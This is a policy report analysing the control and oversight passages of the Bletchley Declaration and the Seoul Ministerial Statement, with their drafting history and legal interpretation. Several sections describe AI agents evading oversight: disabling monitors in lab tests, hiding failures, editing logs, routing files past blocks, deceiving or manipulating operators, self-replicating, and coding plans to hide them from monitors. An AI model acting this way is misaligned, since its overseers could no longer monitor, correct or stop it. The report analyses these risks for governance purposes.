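# Loss of control and evasion of human oversight in the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement: what the texts say and whether lawmakers reused them

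## What were the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and what force do their texts have?

The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement are diplomatic texts on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Declaration on 1 November 2023, at a summit in England. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted the Statement in South Korea on 22 May 2024. Each contains a short passage about people failing to control AI systems. The Declaration mentions "unintended issues of control", and the Statement mentions models that might "evade human oversight". Neither text is law. Legislators in Europe and the United States have since addressed the same concern in laws and bills, sometimes in similar words, but it is hard to establish how much of that wording comes from the summits.

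### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called the first summit and held it at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which set out the scope beforehand, focused the agenda on two risks, misuse (for instance by someone planning a biological or cyber attack) and loss of control over advanced systems. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to existing international processes and each country's own policy.

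About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the Bletchley summit, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). All the countries present agreed the Declaration on the first day. Britain, as chair, also published notes of that day's roundtables, which the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) says were not British policy. A smaller group met on the second day. Leaders of ten countries, the EU and ten AI developers backed a plan to test new models before and after release, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China had joined the Declaration but had no part in this plan. The summit also started a scientific review of frontier AI under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

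### Seoul, May 2024

The UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) announced that South Korea had agreed to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within about six months. Britain and South Korea held it on 21 and 22 May 2024. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, leaders met by video on the first day, digital ministers met in person on the second, and the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting. The hosts had added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Critics thought this diluted what had made Bletchley unusual, and CSIS said their criticism had some merit.

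The two main Seoul texts are easy to confuse because their names are similar. Leaders of the EU and the ten countries that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley issued the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, together with a Statement of Intent on safety science. The Declaration is a general text about cooperation between governments and between their new AI safety institutes, and it has no passage on control or oversight. That passage appears only in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which a much larger group adopted the next day. Citing "the Seoul Declaration" for the warning about oversight is therefore a mistake, but an easy one to make, because the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts on one page under that title.

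| Date | Document | Who agreed or issued it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later |
| 1 November 2023 | Roundtable Chairs' Summaries | Britain, as chair |
| 2 November 2023 | Safety Testing: Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes | Britain, as chair, for ten countries, the EU and ten AI developers |
| 2 November 2023 | Chair's Statement on a "State of the Science" Report | Britain, as chair, with the support of the countries present |
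| 2 November 2023 | Chair's Summary | Britain, as chair |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Leaders of ten countries and the EU |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Statement of Intent (annex to the Seoul Declaration) | The same leaders |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies; others joined later |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and an EU representative |

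Of the 28 countries that agreed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit, 25 later adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Brazil, China and Ireland did not, although Ireland belongs to the EU, which adopted both texts. Mexico and New Zealand adopted the Seoul statement without having agreed the earlier declaration. New Zealand became the 26th country to support both when it joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, according to a note at the foot of the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

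China took part in the ministers' sessions at Seoul but did not adopt the Statement, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024). The regulatory news service MLex reported the same on the day in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* also notes that China's representatives attended in person. None of the three accounts gives a reason for China's decision. China has therefore endorsed the Bletchley wording on control but not the Seoul wording on oversight.

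### The terms

Frontier AI means, roughly, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Bletchley Declaration describes them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and it includes some specialised systems that could do comparable harm. Because of the word "today's", the threshold rises as models improve, and a model that was at the frontier in November 2023 has long since fallen below it.

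*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), part of the scientific review that began at Bletchley, gives a fuller definition of alignment: an AI system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that fit what people intend or value, or the norms they hold. Those people may be the system's developers, its users or society as a whole, depending on the situation. Misalignment can occur without anything like malice. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that fitted its training perfectly but wasn't the one they intended.

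A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory tests in which some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after experimenters gave them a goal to achieve "at all costs". These results show that the models could do so under pressure, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the models would do so in ordinary work. Measuring that propensity needs a different test. A law that regulates capability will cover many models that never misbehave, while a law that regulates propensity depends on evidence that is harder to gather.

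Human oversight is people's ability to monitor an AI system and intervene in what it does. Loss of control is more serious, because people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system. A system can evade oversight without people losing control of it. For example, an AI agent might hide a failed task from the software that monitors it, but its operator could still switch it off. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat oversight evasion as one of seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, alongside others such as deception and autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a system makes or maintains copies or variants of itself.

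Experts have not settled on one definition of loss of control. In the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, a system must operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar. It covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). If a company could not shut down a model for two hours and then succeeded by cutting the power, the episode would fit the code's description but probably not the glossary's. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature and found this disagreement about recovery. It also found that definitions differ on whether the criterion is control or oversight, and on whether the AI must be more intelligent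 than humans or only sufficiently capable.

### Soft law and harder kinds

Both summit texts are soft law, meaning agreed statements of intention that create no legally enforceable duty. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers "recognize", "encourage" and "plan to", where a treaty would use "shall". The Bletchley governments promised risk-based policies but allowed that approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The closest the Seoul text comes to a deadline is an "ambition" to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in France. Neither text has a ratification clause, a monitoring body or a penalty. According to the UK Government, several participants at Bletchley suggested that existing voluntary commitments would eventually need a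 legal or regulatory footing.

The legal force of a sentence depends on the document it appears in. Suppose a summit declaration said, "Advanced AI systems may escape human control and cause serious harm." The sentence would record a concern that governments share. If a developer's system then escaped, the developer would not have breached the declaration, and no court could order a government to act on it.

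If the same sentence appeared in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs in the preamble of an EU law, it would still impose no duty. But the law's articles do impose duties, and a judge may use a recital to interpret an unclear article. For example, if an article obliged developers to assess "systemic risks" without saying whether escape from control is one of them, the sentence could influence the judge's decision. Without such an article to interpret, it would have no such effect.

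A statutory definition can change what the law requires, even though it imposes no duty by itself. Suppose a legislature writes: "'Control incident' means an event in which an advanced AI system escapes human control and causes serious harm." This definition sets the scope of every duty elsewhere in the statute that uses the term, so changing three words can add or remove obligations for a whole industry. One such duty might be: "A developer shall report a control incident to the agency within 15 days." A developer who misses that deadline breaks the law, and the agency may be able to seek a penalty.

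California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier AI must report, as Stix and colleagues note. They also quote a long definition of loss of control from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. A definition in a bill binds nobody unless the legislature enacts it, but it is good evidence of the wording lawmakers were considering.

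### How to recognise borrowing

A later law can resemble a summit text because its drafters copied the text, because both sets of drafters used an older source, or because the summit prompted a scientific report or company policy that legislators then read. An earlier date, distinctive shared wording, explicit attribution and a drafting record help to tell these cases apart.

Lawmakers can only have copied a summit text if it existed before the words entered their draft, which may have happened years before the law passed. A later date does not prove copying, because anything written about AI after November 2023 is later than the Bletchley Declaration, whether or not it borrowed from it.

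Distinctive shared words carry more weight, and the weight depends on how odd the words are. Consider the invented summit sentence again beside an equally invented statute of the following year:

A summit text might include a warning that advanced AI systems may escape human control and cause serious harm, whereas a statute might require developers to report any event in which this happens.

The overlapping phrases "advanced AI system", "human control" and "serious harm" are all stock phrases. Two drafters could easily arrive at them independently, particularly if both had read the same research or taken advice from the same expert. If both texts had warned of AI "slipping its keepers' leash", coincidence would be a poor explanation, though both could still have drawn on a common source. "Loss of control" is among the most ordinary of such phrases. Stix and colleagues found it in the safety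 language of aviation, where it can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, and of the car industry, where it can mean that a vehicle swerves off the driver's intended path.

Even when texts share near-identical wording, it may be unclear how the wording passed between them. In the definitions that Stix and colleagues collected, the *International AI Safety Report*, a research agenda known as the Singapore Consensus and a 2025 expert statement from Shanghai all describe AI systems that "come to operate outside of" human or anyone's control. It is unlikely that all three arrived at that phrase independently. Bengio is the first-named author of both the report and the Singapore text, so he is the most likely link between those two, but comparing the sentences alone would not reveal this.

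Explicit attribution can show that a law borrowed from a summit text when comparing their wording cannot settle the question. A recital, an explanatory memorandum or a sponsor's statement may name the summit text as the source of a passage. The attribution has to concern the words in question, because a law whose preamble welcomes the Bletchley summit in general terms may still take its definitions from elsewhere. The remaining evidence is the drafting record, which includes successive drafts, amendments, committee papers and the drafters' recollections. If a phrase is missing from the draft before a summit but appears in the next one, and a negotiator's note gives the summit text as its origin, little doubt remains that it was copied. Often no such note exists, or the legislature has not published it, and an investigator may then be able to show only that copying was possible, or even likely.

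## What does the Bletchley Declaration mean by "unintended issues of control"?

The Bletchley Declaration has one sentence on how people might fail to control advanced AI. It names two sources of risk from frontier models, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but defines none of these words. The next sentence of the UK Government's published text attributes these issues partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the Declaration, although Britain used it in nearly everything else it published about the summit. Those other papers, and a blunter draft that journalists saw two weeks beforehand, are the best evidence of what the sentence on control means.

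### What British officials meant by loss of control

The pairing of misuse with control goes back to the scope paper, which the UK Government first published in September 2023. The paper names "loss of control risks" as its second category and describes them as risks from advanced AI that people would want to be "aligned" with their values and intentions. It gives examples of misuse but barely defines loss of control, because it describes only the kind of system involved, not what would go wrong.

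Still, the scope paper already connects control with alignment, as the Declaration's sentence on control does. It also defines frontier AI in almost the same words as the Declaration, so the two texts clearly share some drafting. But the online version of the scope paper was updated on 31 October 2023, so its line about control may date from after September.

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, explains the idea much more fully. A disclaimer says it represents neither government policy nor the views of the eight outside experts who commented on it. *Frontier AI* describes two ways people could lose control and notes that the first would make the second easier.

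The first is gradual and does not require any AI system to misbehave. Organisations hand important decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or more effective than people, and users tend to trust automated output too much. The more an economy depends on these systems, the harder it becomes to take the decisions back. The paper compares this with climate change, where many people can see a problem coming and still find it hard to stop. If a power company let an AI system balance its grid, and ten years later employed no engineers who could do the job by hand, it could switch the system off only by risking a blackout.

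The second way is for AI systems to "actively seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". According to the paper, a system would need both a disposition to do this, usually called a propensity, and the capability to succeed when people try to stop it.

The disposition could come from a person who, for example, gives a system the objective of preserving itself. It could also come from training that leaves the system with a goal its developers never intended. Even if nobody designed the system to seek power, reducing human control would help it achieve many such goals, because it could no longer pursue them once people switched it off or corrected it.

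The UK government reported only early signs of the relevant capabilities. In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one opinion, and afterwards they agreed with that opinion considerably more often. Models could keep up a lie in simple deception games. They could also do some of the tasks involved in autonomous replication, though no system at the time could replicate on its own. Officials judged that these capabilities did not yet pose significant risks. A catastrophe would also require AI to gain some control over high-impact systems, such as military or financial ones.

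The paper reports that many experts thought losing control was very unlikely, while many others thought a permanent and catastrophic loss was a real possibility. Officials called loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". They gave no probability of their own, and their case for more research did not depend on one.

### The draft and the final text

*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), a Bloomberg report of 19 October, quoted a draft of the communiqué, dated 16 October, that the summit's participants had received. The draft's sentence on control described the second of the two ways of losing control, in which the AI system itself acts to gain influence. The quoted passages do not mention the gradual handover of decisions. Bloomberg printed only extracts, so only those passages can be compared with the final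 text.

| Draft of 16 October 2023 | Declaration of 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|
| "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
| "issues of control" | "unintended issues of control" |
| "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
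| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |

Removing the clause about influence had the largest effect of any change. The draft sentence described something an AI system would do, and a government that endorsed it would have accepted that AI systems may come to pursue power, which is the part of the British account that experts disputed most. The final text mentions only "issues", with no actor, so readers have to infer how those issues would arise.

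This makes the Declaration's sentence both broader and vaguer. It still covers a system that gathers influence because it learned the wrong goal. It also covers a system with no such tendency that misreads an instruction and carries on before its operators can interrupt it. But the signatories no longer say that either case is likely, or which one they have in mind.

The word "unintended" separates control from misuse more clearly than the draft did. In the British discussion paper, a terrorist who instructs an AI system to escape human control is one possible cause of losing control. Under the Declaration, that case fits better with "intentional misuse", and the remaining control risks are accidents. The gradual handover is harder to classify, because the power company intended every step but not its eventual dependence on the system. The Declaration doesn't specify how to classify such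 a case.

The reference to alignment connects the sentence to an established research problem, but one with its own ambiguities. The governments do not say whose intent counts. A system that keeps people scrolling for as long as possible may do what its developer wanted but the opposite of what its users want. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, welcomed the text in a same-day response, *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, but warned that "key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined".

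Alignment can also be a very wide category. The UK government's discussion paper described discrimination by a biased model as a kind of alignment problem, because the developers did not intend it. By that standard, recruitment software that unfairly rejects women has a fault relating to alignment with human intent, although few people would call it a control problem. Conversely, if operators can't stop a model because someone wired the shutdown switch wrongly, they have a control problem unrelated to alignment. Read strictly, the Declaration's sentence covers only control problems that are also alignment problems.

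The draft also ranked misuse and control above every other safety risk from frontier AI. The final text calls these risks "substantial" and says they "may" arise, without ranking them. A government more worried about disinformation, for example, could agree to the final version without conceding that control mattered more.

Replacing "dangerous" has a smaller effect. A dangerous capability is by nature a threat, whereas a "significant" one might be the ability to discover new medicines. "Harmful" is closer to the original but shifts attention to the damage done. The final text also softens other passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted. AI "must" be safe and human-centric in the draft but "should" be in the final text, and "clear" evaluation metrics became "appropriate" ones.

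Although the drafters softened other parts of the passage, they kept "catastrophic", its strongest word, and changed the "significant" just before it to "serious", which is if anything stronger. The governments were evidently still willing to say that frontier AI could do enormous damage, but they said less about how it would happen and which risk came first. The EU later reused this final wording, without the clause about influence, in its AI Act.

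### Who asked for the changes?

No public record names the person or government responsible, but EU documents narrow down the dates. The European Commission was due to inform member states' officials about the summit text on 17 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2023). Milligan and Deutsch reported that officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. By that date the Council had a restricted document, *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States’ positions* (2023), subtitled "Final version of the communiqué".

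After that, the member states had little opportunity to change anything. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2023) lists the endorsement among items that their ambassadors approved without discussion on 27 October. In its *Written Procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023), the Council then asked each government to vote yes or no. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) confirms that all of them had voted yes by the afternoon of 30 October. If the document they approved has the same text as the Declaration, the drafters rewrote the control sentence between 16 and 25 October. The texts probably match, but this is hard to check because the approved document is restricted.

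Milligan and Deutsch reported only the EU's position on control. The EU wanted the agreed approach to match its own AI legislation, with some attention to advanced systems and loss of control. That suggests the EU wanted the subject to stay in the communiqué, but it gives no information about the clause on influence.

Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start*, a *Fortune* column published the same day as the Declaration, attributed the text's general character to lobbying before the summit and compromise between rivals such as China and the United States. He did not attribute any particular phrase to anyone, and nothing in these accounts supports attributing the wording to China. Meyer noted that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures against existential risk than those in the Declaration,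 although this was not China's official position.

The clause may also have been deleted out of scientific caution, since it described a disputed scenario. But Britain included the scenario in its discussion paper, which repeats the clause about influence nearly word for word. According to the UK Government's summary of the summit, the paper was published on 25 October, the same date as the EU's "final version". In the paper, officials could attribute the idea to "some experts" and add that others contested it. A short communiqué that 28 countries and the EU had to endorse had less room for such qualifications. This is a plausible reason for the deletion, but the actual motive is unknown.

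The milder phrase "issues of control" was already in the draft on 16 October, so later negotiations cannot explain why the Declaration uses it where British papers use "loss of control".

### What the governments asked of developers

The declaration mentions control a second time in a paragraph about responsibility for safety. The governments affirm that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through safety testing and evaluations. The governments also "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities, partly "to prevent misuse and issues of control".

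This second phrase omits the words "unintended" and "alignment". Read alone, it could include someone deliberately removing a system from human control, but the drafters probably just shortened the earlier phrase. Bloomberg's quotation from the matching passage in the draft stops before any mention of misuse or control. That mention may have been added after the draft, or Bloomberg may have left it out.

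The governments encouraged developers only to be open about their plans, and only to a "context-appropriate" degree. A developer that announces it will test every new model for attempts to deceive its evaluators, and delay release if a model fails, has done what they encouraged. Another developer could reasonably claim the same after promising an annual review by its own staff, with no consequences attached.

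Seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published safety policies on 27 October, before the summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues examined the policies of six companies and found that they lacked key details. At the summit, participants pressed all frontier developers to improve and publish such policies.

Participants also made more concrete proposals about control than the Declaration does. The chair's summary includes a suggestion that any AI used in critical infrastructure should have "an infallible off-switch", and the scientists' roundtable called for off switches that nobody could remove. Such a requirement would be much easier to check than a request for context-appropriate transparency. It would also apply to a control failure whatever its cause, so nobody would have to establish what the developers had intended.

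### The roundtable on loss of control

Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired a roundtable on losing control of frontier AI, the third of eight on the summit's first day. The UK Government's notes of the discussion are more reassuring than the Declaration in some respects and more drastic in others.

Participants said the AI systems of 2023 were "relatively easily controlled" because they needed a human to prompt them, generally failed at planning over time towards a goal, and could do little in the physical world. They expected later models to overcome these limits to some extent. AI agents now complete long tasks with little prompting, so the finding can't be relied on for today's systems.

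According to the notes, participants thought the models of the day posed no existential risk. They thought it was unclear whether anyone could ever build systems that would "substantially evade human oversight and control", a phrase close to the one ministers adopted in Seoul six months later. But they found too little evidence to rule out an existential risk from future models that were misaligned, misused or poorly controlled.

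The notes then raise the possibility of tighter restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, "or potentially even a pause", so that people could enjoy the benefits of existing AI while safety research continued. Participants thought the success of this approach depended on whether governments could stop bad actors from getting round the rules. They also wanted rigorous testing in secure environments and said that people should not hand certain decisions to AI. That last point addresses the gradual loss of control, which the leaked draft had omitted.

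The roundtable discussed a pause as an option, but the Declaration mentions neither a pause nor a restriction. Britain published the roundtable notes as chair, so they cannot show that the 28 countries supported a pause. Some coverage understated the roundtable's concern. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* quoted the lines about easily controlled systems and the absence of existential risk, and contrasted them with a year of warnings from "AI doomsayers". It left out the sentence about insufficient evidence and the possible pause. Readers of that account would think the roundtable had largely dismissed the problem, when it had done so only for the systems of the time.

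### The dispute over the summit's focus

Many critics feared that a summit about hypothetical loss of control would draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing. On the summit's first day Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, asked in a speech at the American embassy in London whether losing a healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential" for an older person. CSIS called this a more diplomatic version of what a large group of sceptics was saying. Some in civil society argued that powerful companies had captured the idea of AI safety for their own purposes. According to CSIS, most of the civil society organisations in town for the summit were not invited to Bletchley Park and met at the British Library instead.

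People at the summit made a similar point. The fourth roundtable, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, concluded that known frontier AI was already "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Ó hÉigeartaigh supported work on frontier risks but wrote that it must not detract from dealing with concrete harms, many of which affect vulnerable communities.

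Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, had a different complaint. OpenUK (2023), a British organisation for open technology, reported that they considered the focus on existential risk misguided and expected it to lead to excessive regulation that would damage open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify. They and about 150 others signed a statement, published by Mozilla, that described open AI as "an antidote, not a poison". Critics who cared most about present harms often wanted more regulation, so the organisers could not have satisfied both groups by changing the agenda.

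The organisers did have an answer for the first group. In the scope paper, they denied that they were minimising bias, misinformation or job losses, and said the summit should complement the work of bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe without duplicating it. Sunak argued in a speech on 26 October that governments should deal with immediate harms alongside frontier risks. The chair's summary also records the view that addressing one is "not mutually exclusive" with addressing the other.

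This is fair but incomplete. Governments can work on both, and the Declaration lists fairness, privacy, bias and "appropriate human oversight" among issues it calls "critically important". But the critics' complaint was about priorities, and the Declaration's plan for further work supports it. The agenda of shared research, safety testing and risk-based policies is explicitly for frontier AI risk. The governments mostly welcomed other bodies' work on the harms already under way.

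## What does the Seoul ministerial statement say about evading oversight?

Six months after Bletchley, ministers in Seoul described the control problem much more specifically. In paragraph 1.4 of the AI Seoul Summit's ministerial statement, they recognise that severe risks could come from a frontier model or system's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They list safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, and autonomous replication and adaptation as routes to evasion. The sentence ends with "conducted without explicit human approval or permission", and it is unclear how much of the list those words limit.

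### Capability or propensity

The "or" between capability and propensity makes the warning broad. In the British discussion paper, an AI system could take control from people only if it had both, but in paragraph 1.4 either one is enough for a severe risk. The warning therefore covers a model that could disable its monitoring software but has never tried to, as well as one that keeps trying and failing.

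There is good reason to worry about a model that has either the capability or the disposition to evade oversight, even without the other. A user's instruction or a change in training could give a capable but well-behaved model the disposition, and the next version of a model that tried and failed may succeed. But harmless software can also have the capability, since any good coding agent can edit a log file, which is one way to hide what it has done.

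The ministers also used the phrase "model or system". A model is the trained software, while a system also includes the tools and other software around it. A language model that can only answer questions in a chat window can't rent a server, but it might be able to if it had a web browser and a payment account. A developer who tested only the model would miss this risk. Paragraph 1.2 lists the "broader system into which an AI model may be integrated" among the things to consider when assessing risk.

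Propensity gets less attention in the rest of the text. Paragraph 1.2 includes it among the possible criteria for assessing risk, but paragraph 1.3 and the plan for further work at the end cover only defining and measuring capabilities. Ministers therefore named propensity as a possible source of severe risk but planned no work to define it, perhaps because it is harder to test than capabilities.

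### The three routes

Safeguard circumvention means getting around the measures meant to limit or monitor a system. Suppose a company blocks its AI agent from uploading files to outside websites but overlooks email, and the agent emails the files instead. The agent has got past a safeguard without lying to anyone. Paragraph 1.4 concerns the model itself getting around safeguards, while paragraph 1.2 concerns people attacking or manipulating them.

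Manipulation and deception usually target the people overseeing a system. An agent deceives its operator if it reports that it ran a safety check when it didn't. It could also manipulate an operator using only true statements, for instance by stressing a deadline until the tired operator approves something without reading it. Paragraph 1.4 is about deceiving the people in charge of the system. The Bletchley Declaration had also mentioned deception, but it referred to models that could "manipulate content or generate deceptive content", such as a fake video of a politician, which would deceive the public.

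Autonomous replication and adaptation, a term AI researchers already used before the summit, differs from the other routes because the system need not hide anything or deceive anyone. A system that copies itself to another computer, pays for the computing power and adjusts to its new surroundings evades oversight because an operator can switch off one copy while others keep running elsewhere. This route is also the closest to loss of control.

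An agent could combine these routes, for example by tricking an engineer into giving it a password, using the password to remove a spending limit, and then paying for servers to run copies of itself. The list isn't exhaustive, because ministers introduced it with "including through". A model that disguised its plans in a code its monitors couldn't read would also be evading oversight, whether or not that counted as deception.

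### What needs human approval?

The phrase "conducted without explicit human approval or permission" directly follows "autonomous replication and adaptation". It could qualify only that route to evading oversight, or all three.

American courts have two competing rules of thumb for this kind of ambiguity. Under the last-antecedent canon, a closing phrase modifies only the item just before it, and under the series-qualifier canon it modifies the whole list. LawProse's *Last antecedent canon vs series qualifier canon* discusses a Supreme Court case about a list of three sexual offences that ended with "involving a minor or ward". The majority applied those words only to the last offence, and the dissenters applied them to all three. In *Facebook v. Duguid*, by contrast, a near-unanimous Court relied on the series-qualifier canon. Crews (2021), in *The So-Called Series-Qualifier Canon*, agreed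 with Justice Alito that the majority had treated the canon too much like a rule. Neither canon would automatically settle the meaning of a statute, let alone a diplomatic text.

The phrase more naturally applies only to replication. The verb "conduct" fits replication better than deception, and no comma separates the phrase from the words before it. The limit also matters most for replication, because companies routinely run thousands of copies of a model and ministers had no reason to call that a severe risk.

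The Japanese version supports this reading. Japanese puts a phrase of this kind before the noun it describes, so the translators had to choose where to put it. In the AI Seoul Summit's *安全、革新的で包摂的なAIの発展のためのソウル閣僚声明* (2024), which Japan's communications ministry put on its website, the words about approval come after "or" and directly before "autonomous replication and adaptation". If they were meant to cover the whole list, the translators would more naturally have put them at the front. This is good evidence of how officials in one participating country understood the sentence, but it doesn't show that all 27 countries agreed.

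Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* also did not apply the phrase to deception. It described systems that evade oversight or "act otherwise autonomously without explicit human approval or permission". But this paraphrase replaces replication with any unapproved autonomous action, a far broader category that would include an agent booking a flight without asking.

The choice between the readings matters little for capability, because a model that can copy itself with permission can presumably also do so without it. It matters more for propensity, because a model may behave very differently on its own than when following a user's instructions.

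| What a model tends to do | If the phrase covers only replication | If the phrase covers all three routes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide failed tasks from its operator, unprompted | On the list | On the list |
| Disable monitoring software when any user asks | On the list | Not on the list |
| Copy itself to outside servers, unprompted | On the list | On the list |
| Copy itself to outside servers when any user asks | Not on the list | Not on the list |

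If the phrase about human approval covers all three routes, the list excludes a model that would help any thief switch off a bank's monitoring software, because a human has explicitly approved the act. Ministers almost certainly did not want that, which is another reason to prefer the reading that covers only replication. Even under the broader reading, the general words about evading oversight might still cover the model, because the list is only illustrative.

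Under either reading, the wording on replication leaves a gap because ministers didn't specify whose approval counts. If a criminal tells a stolen model to copy itself onto rented servers, a human has approved the copying. The text doesn't limit "human" to someone with authority over the system, though a sensible reader would assume that limit.

The word "explicit" raises a similar problem. A developer might give an agent an account that can start new servers, and the agent might use it to launch copies of itself. The account settings would allow this, but nobody would have approved it. "Explicit" suggests that the settings aren't enough, if it applies to "permission" as well as "approval".

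### How far did ministers go beyond Bletchley?

Unlike the final Bletchley text, the Seoul statement describes something a model might do. But ministers didn't restore the clause about AI systems seeking influence that the Bletchley drafters had deleted. A model could evade oversight for many reasons other than seeking influence. For example, it might disable a monitor because its training rewarded finished tasks and the monitor slowed it down. A government could therefore accept the Seoul sentence without accepting that AI systems will come to pursue power. Testers can also check whether a model evades oversight without settling why.

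Ministers also ranked the danger of evading oversight higher than the Bletchley governments had. Paragraph 1.3 concerns models that could "meaningfully assist" terrorists or other non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons. In paragraph 1.4, ministers recognised that "such severe risks" could also come from models evading human oversight. They gave no other examples of severe risk and left out cyberattacks, although the Bletchley governments had singled out cybersecurity along with biotechnology.

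Still, ministers had much more to build on for weapons. They cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and a UN Security Council resolution, but no treaty on AI that evades oversight. They also didn't say how much harm makes a risk "severe". A reader can roughly estimate the severity of a chemical weapon from the number of people it might kill, but evading oversight isn't a harm in itself, and its severity depends on what the system does afterwards.

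The Seoul statement is also more specific about the remedy than the Bletchley Declaration, which, in the UK Government's text, included human oversight as one item in a general list. In Seoul, ministers wanted to work with companies on safeguards "such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight". A company could have that capacity without using it, for example if it had a working off switch but nobody watching the system, and ministers didn't explain whether that would be "meaningful". Oversight can't be the only safeguard against a model that evades it. Keeping the model away from money and outside servers, for instance, would still help after it had deceived its operator.

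Ministers hedged these claims, writing that severe risks "could be posed" by a "potential" capability or propensity to evade oversight. They did not claim that any existing model had either. They also used "could be posed" for weapons, but they noted the importance of gathering "further empirical data" only in paragraph 1.4, on evasion. They wanted those data specifically on models with highly advanced agentic capabilities, meaning the ability to carry out long tasks with little supervision. They seem to have thought the evidence on evasion was thinner than the evidence on weapons.

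But in the same sentence, the Seoul ministerial statement acknowledges "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of these models, which is unusually strong language for a text of this kind. Governments could therefore quote the sentence to support either acting or waiting for the data it says is needed.

Early summaries of the text omitted some of these qualifications. The UK Government's press release left out propensity, safeguard circumvention and the words about human approval. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) opened by listing AI's "ability to dodge human control" among its potential dangers. That wording replaces evading oversight with evading control, and a reader could easily think it meant AI already had this ability.

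### The promise to find thresholds

In paragraph 1.2, ministers also acknowledged their role in identifying thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". In paragraph W3, they planned to identify these thresholds with companies, civil society and academics, and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. Their "ambition" was to have proposals ready before the French summit.

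Others described this as a firmer commitment than it was. The British press release announced "shared risk thresholds", and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Computer Weekly's headline described governments as setting "red lines". In the statement itself, governments only planned to identify thresholds, and did not commit to adopting any or to stopping a model that crossed one.

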